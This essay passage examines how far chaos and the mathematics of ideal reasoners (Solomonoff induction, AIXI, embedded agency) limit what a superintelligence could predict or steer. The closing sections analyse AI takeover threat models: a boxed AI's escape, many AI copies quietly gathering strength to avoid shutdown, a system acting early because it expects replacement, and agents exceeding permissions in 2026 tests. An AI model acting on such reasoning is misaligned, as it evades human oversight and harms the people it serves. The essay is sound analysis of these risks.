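AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence of chaos in neurons. In one experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and people. Below nine flashes a second, the neurons responded the same way to each flash. At higher rates, their response repeated only every second flash, then every fourth, and above fifteen flashes a second it became chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically but settle into a regular rhythm when the animal encounters a smell it has learned.

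The evidence for chaos in the whole brain is clear only during epileptic seizures, when errors double about every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At 0.4 seconds per doubling, an error grows by a factor of about 33 million in ten seconds and about 10<sup>45</sup> in a minute. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise. AI Impacts argues that, where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second.

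AI Impacts calls the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable in the long run "clearly false", because people are often predictable. The parts of the brain that matter for a particular choice may not behave chaotically, or their chaos may have steady averages. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, since their brains work in similar ways. Random movements of atoms would change what someone does only if every level, from molecules to whole brain regions, magnified them instead of averaging them out, and nobody has shown whether this happens.

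Other research finds a mixture of order and disorder. RIKEN (2024), a Japanese research institute, reported on a simulated network that received information about an object's location. Individual neurons fired irregularly because of chaos, but their average activity over time was still informative. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from inside twenty people's brains over 3 to 12 days. Their brains settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, and changes in behaviour came with short bursts of chaotic activity. This suggests that a forecaster might do well while someone continues an activity and badly at the moment they switch to another.

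Critics of Heninger and Johnson say that a manipulator doesn't need exact predictions. One reader called forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead "a crazy thing to expect". Another pointed out that human manipulators already succeed without it. Suppose a message has a 3% chance of persuading each reader, independently of the others. Nobody can predict which readers it will persuade, but out of a million it will persuade about 30,000, give or take a few hundred.

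This works less well when the outcome depends on one person, such as the guard of a particular building, although a persuader may be able to try more than once. AI Impacts also warns that the odds may shift unpredictably, and that the best possible predictions of people may be rules of thumb much like those we already use. It suggests studying how effective human brainwashing can be at its best, but had not yet done so at the time of writing.

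### What chaos leaves predictable

Averages are often predictable even when individual events aren't. No one can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but weather records show roughly how many wet days to expect. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence might find such patterns that we have missed. However, some chaotic systems have several long-run patterns of behaviour, and tiny differences at the start decide which one they follow. In others, the averages drift unpredictably. In such systems, past records can mislead even a very good statistician.

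Chaotic systems also still obey physical constraints. Nobody can predict the thirtieth bounce of Heninger's pinball, but the ball will still be moving at its original speed, and it won't have passed through a disk. A forecaster who can't predict a storm's path can still rule out a storm that would need more energy than the atmosphere contains.

Chaotic systems are predictable over short periods, but the length of those periods depends on the system. Tiny errors may double within milliseconds in a small group of neurons. AI Impacts thinks they would take at least 100,000 years to grow much in the slow movement of hot rock inside the Earth, so chaos there doesn't limit forecasts for the next century. But earthquakes are hard to predict, partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault.

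AI Impacts calls some of the stories people tell about the power of AI ridiculous, because they require an AI system to predict chaotic events. In one such story, an AI system locked in a box says something that makes its keeper use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with the AI system in control of microscopic factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that somewhere along the chain, the plan would depend on a chaotic event that no mind could have predicted from inside the box.

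## Whether unlimited computing power would let a mind consider every possibility

Chaos makes it hard to tell which known possibility will happen, but the picnic family had a different problem, because they had never thought of a film crew. Unlimited computing power might seem to solve this problem, since a mind that never ran out of time could consider every possibility. Mathematicians have described such a mind in detail, so we can check how well it would do.

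### A reasoner that weighs every computable world

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed a method of prediction that considers every world a computer could simulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces it to two old ideas. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the facts, while the medieval philosopher William of Ockham preferred the simplest one. *Solomonoff induction*, as the method is called, keeps every theory that fits the facts but gives simpler ones more weight.

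The reasoner records everything it has seen as a string of 0s and 1s. It treats every possible computer program as a world, and the program's output as what someone in that world would see. A program *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, which is the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. The reasoner throws out every program whose output doesn't match its record. It then predicts the next digit by adding up the weights of the remaining programs.

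Suppose the reasoner has seen 01010101. A program that repeats "01" forever might take 20 bits, and one that writes 01010101 and then only 1s might take 30. The shorter program has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If only these two remained, the reasoner would give a 99.9% chance that the next digit is 0. If a 1 came up instead, the reasoner would be surprised. It would rule out the shorter program and give all the weight to the longer one, which was already on its list.

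The method also covers worlds that run partly on chance, as long as a computer could work out the probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter call the hypothesis class "complete" because it contains any reasonable hypothesis. They assume that a computer could in principle simulate the physical world. Most scientists accept this, but Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose as an exception. He has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could reproduce.

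If the assumption holds, this reasoner would never encounter a possibility it hadn't modelled. For example, some of its programs describe kitchens with boiled eggs. But it wouldn't start with a complete world model, because some of its probabilities might be badly wrong.

### How wrong it could be

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the reasoner's errors, which Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, restates and extends. Suppose the world produces each new digit with some true probability, and let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities. For each digit, take the difference between the reasoner's probability and the true one, and square it. Over an unlimited future, the expected total of these squares is at most

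(ln 2 / 2) × *K*,

plus a fixed amount that depends on the programming language. If *K* is 1,000, the limit is about 347.

On average, no more than about 1,390 predictions could miss the true probability by half or more, since 347 / 0.5<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,390. No more than about 35,000 could miss it by a tenth or more. This is a strong guarantee for a reasoner that starts out knowing nothing. However, 1,000 bits is only enough for about 125 letters of text. A program for the surroundings of an actual mind would also have to include every fact that doesn't follow from simple laws. The limit on misses grows in proportion to the program's length.

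The guarantee compares the reasoner with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and even that forecaster can't predict the next number on a roulette wheel.

The limit also does not show when the errors will come. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a world might follow a simple pattern for a long time and then switch to a complicated one. In their example, a picture that takes a million bits to describe appears over and over. The limit on future errors is huge before the picture first appears and tiny after one showing, because the reasoner then only has to predict more of the same. But if the future is nothing like the past, the limit after a long history is almost as high as it was at the start.

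The reasoner has odd expectations about when a pattern will break. The probability it gives to a 0 is always very small after a long run of 1s, but it is slightly higher after a million 1s than after 982,093, because a program that counts to a million can be shorter than one that counts to an irregular number.

All errors of the same size count equally toward the total, however serious their consequences. One of the 1,390 bad predictions might be about a rotten egg, and another about the start of a war. A reasoner could therefore keep its errors well within the limit and still make a ruinous one.

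The guarantee assumes something stronger than unlimited computing power. To add up the weights exactly, the reasoner must know which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without producing it. Turing's proof about programs that never finish implies that no computer, however fast, can work this out in every case. A real computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of the total weight would rise toward the right value, but it could never determine how close the estimate was.

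### A sequence that defeats its predictor

For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which it gets every digit wrong. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives a short proof. The proof builds the sequence one digit at a time, running the predictor on the digits so far and adding the opposite of its prediction. For example, if the predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…

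A better predictor would predict the alternating digits correctly, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence to defeat that predictor. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. If the predictor gives probabilities instead of definite answers, the procedure outputs whichever digit was given the lower probability, and the predictor does no better than random guessing. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner avoids this problem only because no program can compute its predictions, so no program can reliably output the opposite digits.

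Legg then asked how powerful a simple predictor could be. He allowed it unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes. A predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to *n* bits must itself be roughly *n* bits long or longer. For any predictor, a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction produces a sequence the predictor can't learn. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so if the predictor were much shorter than *n* bits, that sequence would be among those it was supposed to learn.

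Predictors that reach this standard exist. For *n* = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a fixed overhead are enough. However, the predictor in Legg's proof contains a count of how many programs of up to 1,000 bits go on producing digits forever. No general method can calculate that number, so the proof doesn't provide a way to write the predictor.

A one-gigabyte program has eight billion bits, so length alone is hardly an obstacle. But the extra bits also have to be the right ones, and Legg notes that for the hardest sequences, a predictor can't learn those bits just by watching the sequence. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, a short program that looks for repeating blocks will eventually learn any sequence that repeats a block of a million random digits.

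The diagonal argument shows that no computable mind can predict everything, but the sequence that defeats a particular mind is very unusual. To produce it, something has to run an accurate copy of the mind and then do the opposite of what the copy predicts. The weather doesn't do this, and a human opponent might try, but would need a copy of the superintelligence and enough computing power to run it.

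### What can go wrong when the reasoner acts

A mind that wants to achieve something also has to choose what to do. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with planning to define an ideal agent called *AIXI*. For each plan, AIXI works out what reward the plan would earn in every program's world that fits the past, and adds up the results:

value of a plan = sum of (2<sup>−*L*</sup> × reward in that program's world).

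AIXI takes the first step of the best plan, observes what happens and calculates again. It will try something new if what it learns is likely to bring more reward later. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent gets more reward on average when simpler worlds are given more weight, though AIXI doesn't get the most in every world.

This average depends on the programming language used to measure the programs' length. For prediction, changing the language adds only a fixed amount to the limit on errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee. With some languages, it starts with a *dogmatic prior*, a set of initial beliefs that keeps it from trying anything new because it expects bad results.

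A woman who has never left her village might believe, at odds of ten to one, that if she ever leaves, her life will be worth 0 forever. Life in the village is worth 0.2, and the best possible life is worth 1. To her, leaving is therefore worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so she stays. Her days in the village would be the same whether her belief is true or false, so they give her no reason to change the odds. She would consider leaving only if the worth of village life fell below about 0.09.

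Unlimited computing power wouldn't help her, because her calculations are already correct. AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but not necessarily of actions it never tries. Such an extreme case requires a strange programming language in which a special rule against leaving is very short. In an ordinary language, the rule would make a program longer and so reduce its weight. But a milder version seems quite possible in a real mind, such as a lasting false belief that some untried method is too dangerous.

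Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can solve the problem. But exploration can be fatal in a world with traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are certain to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any computable world. Such an agent can never stop exploring, because if it gave up on some action, it would fail in a world where one more attempt would have brought perfect rewards forever.

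Suppose the agent keeps trying an action that has a 1% chance of destroying it each time. It has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer do anything that could destroy it. The proof assumes that the agent's actual world offers no way to get almost perfect rewards forever. An agent stuck in a trap still counts as acting as well as possible, because it has no better option.

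One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

AIXI can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a safe action that always earns half a point, or a risky one that earns nothing until some unknown day and a full point from then on. There is a 50% chance that the day never comes. The agent tries the risky action on the first day, when there is a one-in-four chance that it already earns a point. Suppose it tries again on day 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever earn a point is now only 1 in 103, so the agent gives up for good and will never find out if the action starts earning points on day 5,000.

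Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. This guarantee is useful for a machine that learns from a skilled pilot, but a superintelligence would presumably aim to do much better than its human teachers.

A real mind doesn't have to try everything itself. The boy could have dropped a doll, or read about people who had jumped. He would have been relying on the very well supported idea that dolls and boys fall the same way. Traps are a more serious problem for actions that nobody can test safely on a small scale, such as a large change to the Earth's climate.

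### Minds smaller than their world

AIXI considers the world from outside, as a player considers a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such a player, Alexei, with a robot called Emmy. Alexei can hold the whole game in his mind, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand and smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it.

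*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a more formal version of this limit. David Wolpert studied devices that observe, predict and control the universe they belong to, and later work based on his concluded that nobody can completely model the universe from within it. In the simplest case, a trillion-bit memory can't record a world whose state takes more than a trillion bits to describe.

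Emmy might still be able to write down the laws of her world, which could be quite short, but she would have to run them to find out what happens next. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the world as a computer that runs the agent as one of its calculations. Emmy can't simulate that whole computer step by step and get ahead of it, because the simulation would have to include Emmy running the simulation. She has to use approximations, so the exact truth is no longer among the hypotheses she can work with. Demski and Garrabrant point out that many guarantees about learning then fail.

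Suppose a reasoner is sure that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, it is quite normal to have 30 more of one than the other. The reasoner would then give odds of about 190,000 to one in favour of a false belief, and after more tosses it might become just as sure of the other. Its forecasts would be much less wrong than its beliefs, since it would put the chance of heads at 60% or 40% when the true chance was 50%.

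Being part of the world can also confuse an agent about its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs of what each choice would bring. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

This happens because, in logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true whenever the program doesn't take the $10. If the program found a proof that the $5 was worth $5 and the $10 was worth nothing, it would take the $5, and both claims would then be true. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, if someone can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, they can prove the statement. So a proof exists, and a long enough search finds it, which means that more computing power makes the choice worse in this case. But the fault lies in one way of designing an agent, and people don't have this trouble taking the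 $10.

AIXI also can't consider every possibility. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI, so they don't include any world that contains AIXI itself or another agent like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own behaviour and can consider worlds containing other agents of their kind. These agents are still idealised, and a physical mind would have the same trouble as Emmy in fitting its world into its memory.

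### Suspecting that the list is incomplete

A mind that can't list everything might at least know that its list is incomplete. This is hard to express in the usual mathematics. In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that standard models of knowledge, which start from a list of states like Savage's, can't represent a person who has never thought of something.

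A cook who has never thought of boiled eggs illustrates their argument. The cook is also unaware of this gap, so the cook doesn't know about it and doesn't know that they don't know about it. But nobody can know "I have never thought of boiled eggs", because to know it they would have to think of boiled eggs. So in every state, the cook doesn't know about the gap. In the standard models, people know whatever is true in every state, so the cook would know that they don't know about the gap, which is a contradiction.

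The cook can still think "there may be something I haven't thought of", since that doesn't name a specific possibility. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have studied how people can reason about such suspicions. Past experience is one guide. If something a planner hadn't listed upset 14 of their last 200 plans, they might reasonably allow about a 7% chance that something unlisted will upset the next one. But such a record is less useful in a new situation, or for disasters too rare to appear in it.

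The planner can then add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list. It is hard to update, because nobody knows what to expect if it is true. Suppose the cook gives "something else" a 1% chance, and then cracks an egg that doesn't pour. Good and rotten eggs fail to pour only one time in a thousand. If "something else" makes a solid egg 50% likely, its probability jumps to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.83.

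The catch-all's probability rises to just 9% if it makes a solid egg only 1% likely. The cook has no good reason to choose either figure. The catch-all can still be useful as a warning, because evidence that fits nothing on the list is a reason to look for a new explanation.

The catch-all can also help with some choices. The known risk of a rotten sixth egg already meant an average loss of a twentieth of an egg. Suppose the cook also allows a 2% chance of "something else" and guesses that half of such surprises would ruin the five eggs in the bowl. That adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.05 of an egg, which doubles the average loss and may make it worth washing a saucer. The catch-all strengthens the case for the saucer because a saucer guards against many kinds of surprise, but it wouldn't help a cook choose between two precautions that each work against only one specific danger.

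A new possibility can also change the odds between old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that these odds should stay the same, but Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. Suppose the picnic family sees barriers at the park gate and thinks the river has probably flooded. If someone then suggests that a film crew may have put the barriers up, the barriers are weaker evidence of a flood, and a flood becomes less likely compared with a normal river. So a planner who has missed one possibility may be wrong about several others.

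Rathmanner and Hutter offer an answer to part of this problem. In their scheme, the starting weight of any new hypothesis is already fixed, because it depends only on the length of the hypothesis's shortest program. The reasoner can therefore apply all the old evidence to the hypothesis as if it had been on the list from the start. In practice, somebody still has to think of the hypothesis, and nobody can be sure of having found its shortest program.

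### What more computing power would change

The obstacles differ in how much a larger mind could do about them.

| Obstacle | What more computing power would do |
|---|---|
| No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly | Bring the mind closer to the ideal, which it would never reach |
| Every computable predictor has a sequence that defeats it | Make the mind harder for a rival to copy and run |
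| Powerful predictors must be complex | Leave room for a longer program, but not supply the right one |
| False beliefs that discourage exploration | Nothing, if the mind never tests them |
| Traps | Help the mind learn from existing evidence, so that it needs fewer dangerous trials |
| The world is bigger than the mind | Allow a more detailed model, but not a complete one |
| Possibilities that nobody has listed | Lengthen the list, but not show that it is complete |

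The first three limits rule out only a perfect predictor. A mind could fall far short of perfection and still predict much better than people do. If brains are computable too, people face the same limits.

The other four would apply to any superintelligence that had to act in the physical world. They also apply to people, usually more strictly, because people have smaller memories and shorter lists. So a superintelligence would very likely sometimes meet an event it had never considered. How often that would happen depends on how regular the actual world is, and results about all computable worlds can't settle that.

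## Whether a mind that is surprised can still reach its goal

A mind that meets an event it never considered may still reach its goal if it notices the event in time and can respond. People who expect a superintelligence to master the world give this reply to most arguments that it would know too little to do so. Steering something toward an outcome often takes much less foresight than predicting where it will go.

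In pinball, nobody can predict a ball's path between Heninger's three disks for more than about a dozen bounces, yet professionals can keep a ball in play for a very long time. They catch it on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and leads back to the flippers. Each shot requires a forecast of only a second or two, and they avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic.

### Correcting errors while they are small

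In Heninger's machine, errors grow about fivefold with each bounce. If a player launches the ball with an error of a tenth of a millimetre and leaves it alone, the error passes two centimetres by the fourth bounce. But suppose the player can nudge the ball after every bounce, with a camera and a nudge that are both accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre. Each time the error grows to half a millimetre, the player can bring it back to roughly a tenth, and this can go on indefinitely. The player can therefore choose where the hundredth bounce happens, even though they couldn't have predicted it from the launch.

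A system can sometimes be controlled without anyone watching it. A pendulum balanced upright normally falls over at the slightest touch. But if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays up and recovers from a small push. The pivot's top speed has to exceed the speed an object would reach by falling the length of the rod. For a weight on a light 20-centimetre rod, with the pivot moving a centimetre above and below its middle position, that takes about 32 shakes a second.

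The motor never responds to what the pendulum does, so this isn't strictly feedback. It is closer to Gwern's example of warehouse owners painting lines on the floor. In both cases, someone has changed the system so that small surprises no longer matter, without having to predict them.

### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Chaos can even make a system easier to steer. A chaotic system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to regular cycles that it could in principle repeat forever. These cycles are unstable, so the slightest disturbance throws the system off them. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to hold a system on such a cycle. An operator records the system's motion, picks out a useful cycle and waits until the system comes near it. The operator then slightly adjusts some setting each time round to push the system back toward the cycle. The operator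 can work out from the recording how strongly to push, so they don't need the system's equations.

A textbook model of an insect population shows how the calculation works. Let *x* be this year's population as a share of some maximum. Next year's population is *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *r* is the breeding rate. When *r* is 3.9, the population jumps around chaotically, but a population of 0.7436 would repeat itself every year. Suppose this year's population happens to be 0.7486. If nobody does anything, next year's will be

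3.9 × 0.7486 × (1 − 0.7486) = 0.7340,

which is almost twice as far from the target. If someone puts out enough extra food to raise *r* to 3.95, next year's population will be 0.7434, only 0.0002 from the target. The year after, a much smaller adjustment will do.

Ott and his colleagues pointed out that chaos gives the operator more choice. Small adjustments to a system with a stable routine make only small changes, but a chaotic system contains many different cycles, and the operator can switch between them by changing the adjustments. Experimenters soon did this with a physical system. Ott and his colleagues also speculated that brains may need chaos to be flexible.

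One drawback is the wait for the system to come near the chosen cycle, which is longer if the operator can make only tiny adjustments. In the trio's computer example, their formula implies that making the largest allowed adjustment ten times smaller makes the average wait about 15 times longer. Random noise can also knock the system off the cycle, restarting the wait. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a way to shorten the wait in some systems by using their sensitivity to send them quickly to a chosen state.

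A second drawback is reaction time. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, studied systems that change as fast as the equipment can respond, or faster. By the time an operator has measured such a system and worked out the right nudge, it is too late to apply it. They therefore calculate the nudge one or more cycles ahead. Steering still requires some prediction, but only as far ahead as the operator's reaction time.

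All these methods assume that the operator can observe the system accurately and has some way to steer it. Nobody can steer the atmosphere like this, but a planner can often choose a plan that doesn't depend on what can't be predicted. For example, a government that can't predict next year's hurricanes can stop subsidising houses on exposed coasts.

### How far ahead a planner needs to see

In *Prediction* (2021), the economists Millner and Heyen asked how much long-range forecasts are worth to someone who can keep changing course. In their model, a person chooses a number in each period, such as how much a firm produces. The best number changes with outside conditions, and the person loses more the further their choice is from it. The cost of changing the number grows with the square of the change, so a single move of ten units costs ten times as much as ten moves of one unit.

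The best strategy gives little weight to the distant future, even when changing course is difficult and an early warning would allow a gradual change. A 2018 draft by Millner and Heyen gives a formula for this strategy. Suppose that changing course is so difficult that the person follows less than a tenth of the variation in conditions, and that each period counts for 5% less than the one before. The new choice is then a weighted average, with 58% of the weight on the old choice, 19% on current conditions, 21% on the next four periods and 2% on everything after that.

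The two economists compare forecasts directly by imagining that the person has a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts of different lengths. The person does best by putting most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Forecasts more than ten periods ahead get very little, even when changes are very expensive.

Short-range accuracy can matter more than long-range accuracy because forecasts get updated. A forecast for ten periods ahead will be followed by nine more forecasts of the same period before it arrives, and accurate late ones can make up for a poor early one. Ignoring these updates can make a little extra accuracy seem most valuable at long range when the distant future is much more uncertain than the near future.

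Some decisions can't be changed later. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, gives the example of farmers who have to choose their crops at the start of the season. If the weather a couple of months later is different than they expected, they can't plant something else.

The model also assumes that conditions don't depend on what the person does. Millner and Heyen therefore think it applies better to individuals and firms than to large organisations whose actions change the world around them. A powerful superintelligence would be more like one of those large organisations. In the model, no mistake is fatal either, because the person always gets another turn.

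### The value of another try

A long plan looks hopeless if every step has to work the first time. With twenty steps, each 90% likely to succeed, the chance that they all do is

0.9<sup>20</sup> = 0.12.

But suppose the planner can try each step up to three times, and the tries are independent. A step then fails only if all three tries do, which has a chance of 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or one in a thousand. The chance that the whole plan works rises to

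0.999<sup>20</sup> = 0.98.

On average, the plan takes only about 22 tries instead of 20, even though the planner hasn't become any better at predicting which steps will fail. The planner only needs to notice each failure and be able to try again.

Those conditions don't always hold. Some actions allow only one attempt, such as launching a unique spacecraft. Several tries may fail for the same reason, as when a cook keeps boiling an egg for three minutes at an altitude where that isn't long enough. A failed attempt may also alert an opponent or end the plan. Each of the following invented cases starts from the plan with three tries per step and changes one thing.

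| Change to the plan | Chance that all twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Five of the steps allow only one try | 58% |
| Half of first-try failures have a cause that also spoils the other two tries | 35% |
| One failed try in ten ends the plan | 79% |
| The first failure alerts an opponent, who cuts the chance of success on every later try to 50% | 28% |

If failures share causes, even unlimited tries would raise the chance of success only to 36%, because repeating the same action can't fix a mistaken idea. The planner would have to work out why the action failed and try something else. Greater intelligence could help a lot, since a mind with more ideas about what went wrong would have more distinct things to try.

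### How much faster a quick mind could respond

Speed can sometimes replace prediction. Engineers in Tokyo built a robot hand that wins every game of rock-paper-scissors against a person. A high-speed camera detects the shape of the person's hand as it forms, and the robot makes the winning shape within milliseconds, so it doesn't need to guess what the person will choose. A fast computer would not be enough for this without a fast camera and a fast robot hand.

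Suppose an organisation takes one hour to observe a problem, ten to decide what to do and five to do it. If it could think a thousand times faster, its total response time would fall from 16 hours to

1 + 10/1,000 + 5 = 6.01 hours.

The organisation responds less than three times as fast, because observing and acting take as long as before. But the faster response can make a great difference when a problem is growing quickly. A problem that doubles in size every two hours grows 256-fold during a 16-hour response, but only about eightfold during a six-hour one. If the problem doubles every month, the faster response hardly matters.

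In the San Francisco power cut, deciding was the slow part, because Waymo couldn't answer its cars' requests for confirmation fast enough. A mind that answered each request immediately could have prevented the queue of requests without predicting the power cut, as long as its connection to the cars was working. It could not have restored power any sooner if that depended on engineers replacing damaged equipment.

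### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that tests how well AI systems can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world. A player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nothing explains which squares form an object, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to experiment, form a theory, and revise it when the game does something unexpected.

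*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch and that people can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with those people, and it gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. By July it was 7.8%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. These scores all come from the standard version of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what the model can remember. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many reports compared this score with July's 7.8%, which made the improvement look larger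 than it was.

The difference between the harnesses shows how much recovery from surprise depends on memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's version also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these features, that model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

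Astra's way of playing resembled ordinary scientific work. In one test, where it could also write and run its own programs, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It began with a program for navigating the maze, then added others for combat and for the patrols as it discovered them. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Astra's world model did not include the patrols at first, but Astra revised it to include them.

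Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With OpenAI's memory features and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is evidence against the idea that a machine can adapt only by making a vast number of mistakes, though Astra still had to experiment to learn the facts.

These scores may already be out of date because newer models keep appearing. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place in a general ranking of AI models.

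ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. Everything that can happen is on the grid, and the player sees the result of each action immediately. A mistake only adds a few moves. The games therefore show that AI systems can recover from not knowing the rules when experiments are quick and safe. They don't test whether the systems can recover when a result takes a year to arrive or when a single mistake can destroy a company or kill someone.

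### Taking over without a perfect plan

Whether AI could take control from humanity depends partly on whether it can recover from surprises. In the story of the AI system locked in a box, the plan is implausible because the system has to predict every step of a long sequence in advance and can't correct anything once it has spoken. If takeover required a plan like this, the limits of prediction would be very reassuring.

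Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that doesn't depend on such a plan. He considers AI systems that are only about as capable as people but much more numerous. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If those copies worked together against humanity, he thinks they could win without being smarter than us. They could also think faster than people and work without rest.

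A population of AI copies could work the way human organisations do, by trying many things, dropping those that fail and building on those that succeed. Each copy would need to predict only a short way ahead. The world's unpredictability would slow the copies down, as it does people.

Running many copies helps less if they all make the same mistakes. If a thousand independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but if they all depend on the same mistaken idea, they are hardly better than a single attempt. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may well share blind spots. But copies that do different jobs would see different evidence, and one that discovered a mistake could tell all the others.

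The greater difficulty for the copies is that they couldn't simply start over if a takeover failed. People might shut down the computers the copies run on, and would be watching for another attempt. The copies might avoid this by keeping their early steps small and hard to notice, but they would then learn less from each step. People could also observe, respond and try again, with the help of other AI systems.

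The dispute therefore depends on how many failures each side could survive. Even if no mind can predict next month's weather, there is reason to worry if AI systems could quietly gather strength for years and lose little when something went wrong, and less reason if they would have to reveal themselves early and win at the first attempt. Chaos theory doesn't settle which is more likely, because that depends on how closely people watch AI systems and how quickly they can switch them off.

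### Plans that fail halfway

A plan can do harm even if it fails. Some people worry less about an AI system that can do everything it attempts than about one that attempts more than it can reliably do. Such a system might misjudge the effects of changing the climate, a financial system or a power grid, and leave everyone worse off, including itself.

If the twenty-step plan allows only one try per step, and the tenth step is the first to hurt anyone, the plan has a 35% chance of getting through the tenth step but only a 12% chance of reaching the end. It therefore has a 23% chance of hurting people and then failing, which is almost twice its chance of success. Anyone who looked only at the 12% would underestimate the danger.

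A very capable mind that knows its own limits might wait for a better plan if it sees that its current one would probably fail, but this depends on what it expects to lose by waiting. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month might accept a 12% chance of success if it thinks waiting would reduce that chance to 5%. It may also believe that its chance is much better than 12%, because it can't properly allow for contingencies it hasn't modelled.

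The ability to recover from setbacks can make an agent more dangerous. An agent that has misunderstood its task does little damage if it gives up at the first obstacle, but if it keeps looking for another way, it may find one that nobody wanted it to use. In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents went beyond their tests and affected real organisations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, prompted by one of these incidents, of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, while Astra never did. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem considerably. However, OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, and a model that stays within its permissions on one set of tasks may not on another.

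Small failures also give people a chance to learn. Waymo changed its software after the power cut, and OpenAI built its new test after an incident. If people can notice and survive an AI system's mistakes, they too can use feedback to correct it. They lose that advantage if they can't recover from the first serious mistake.

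## Contests with opponents who adapt

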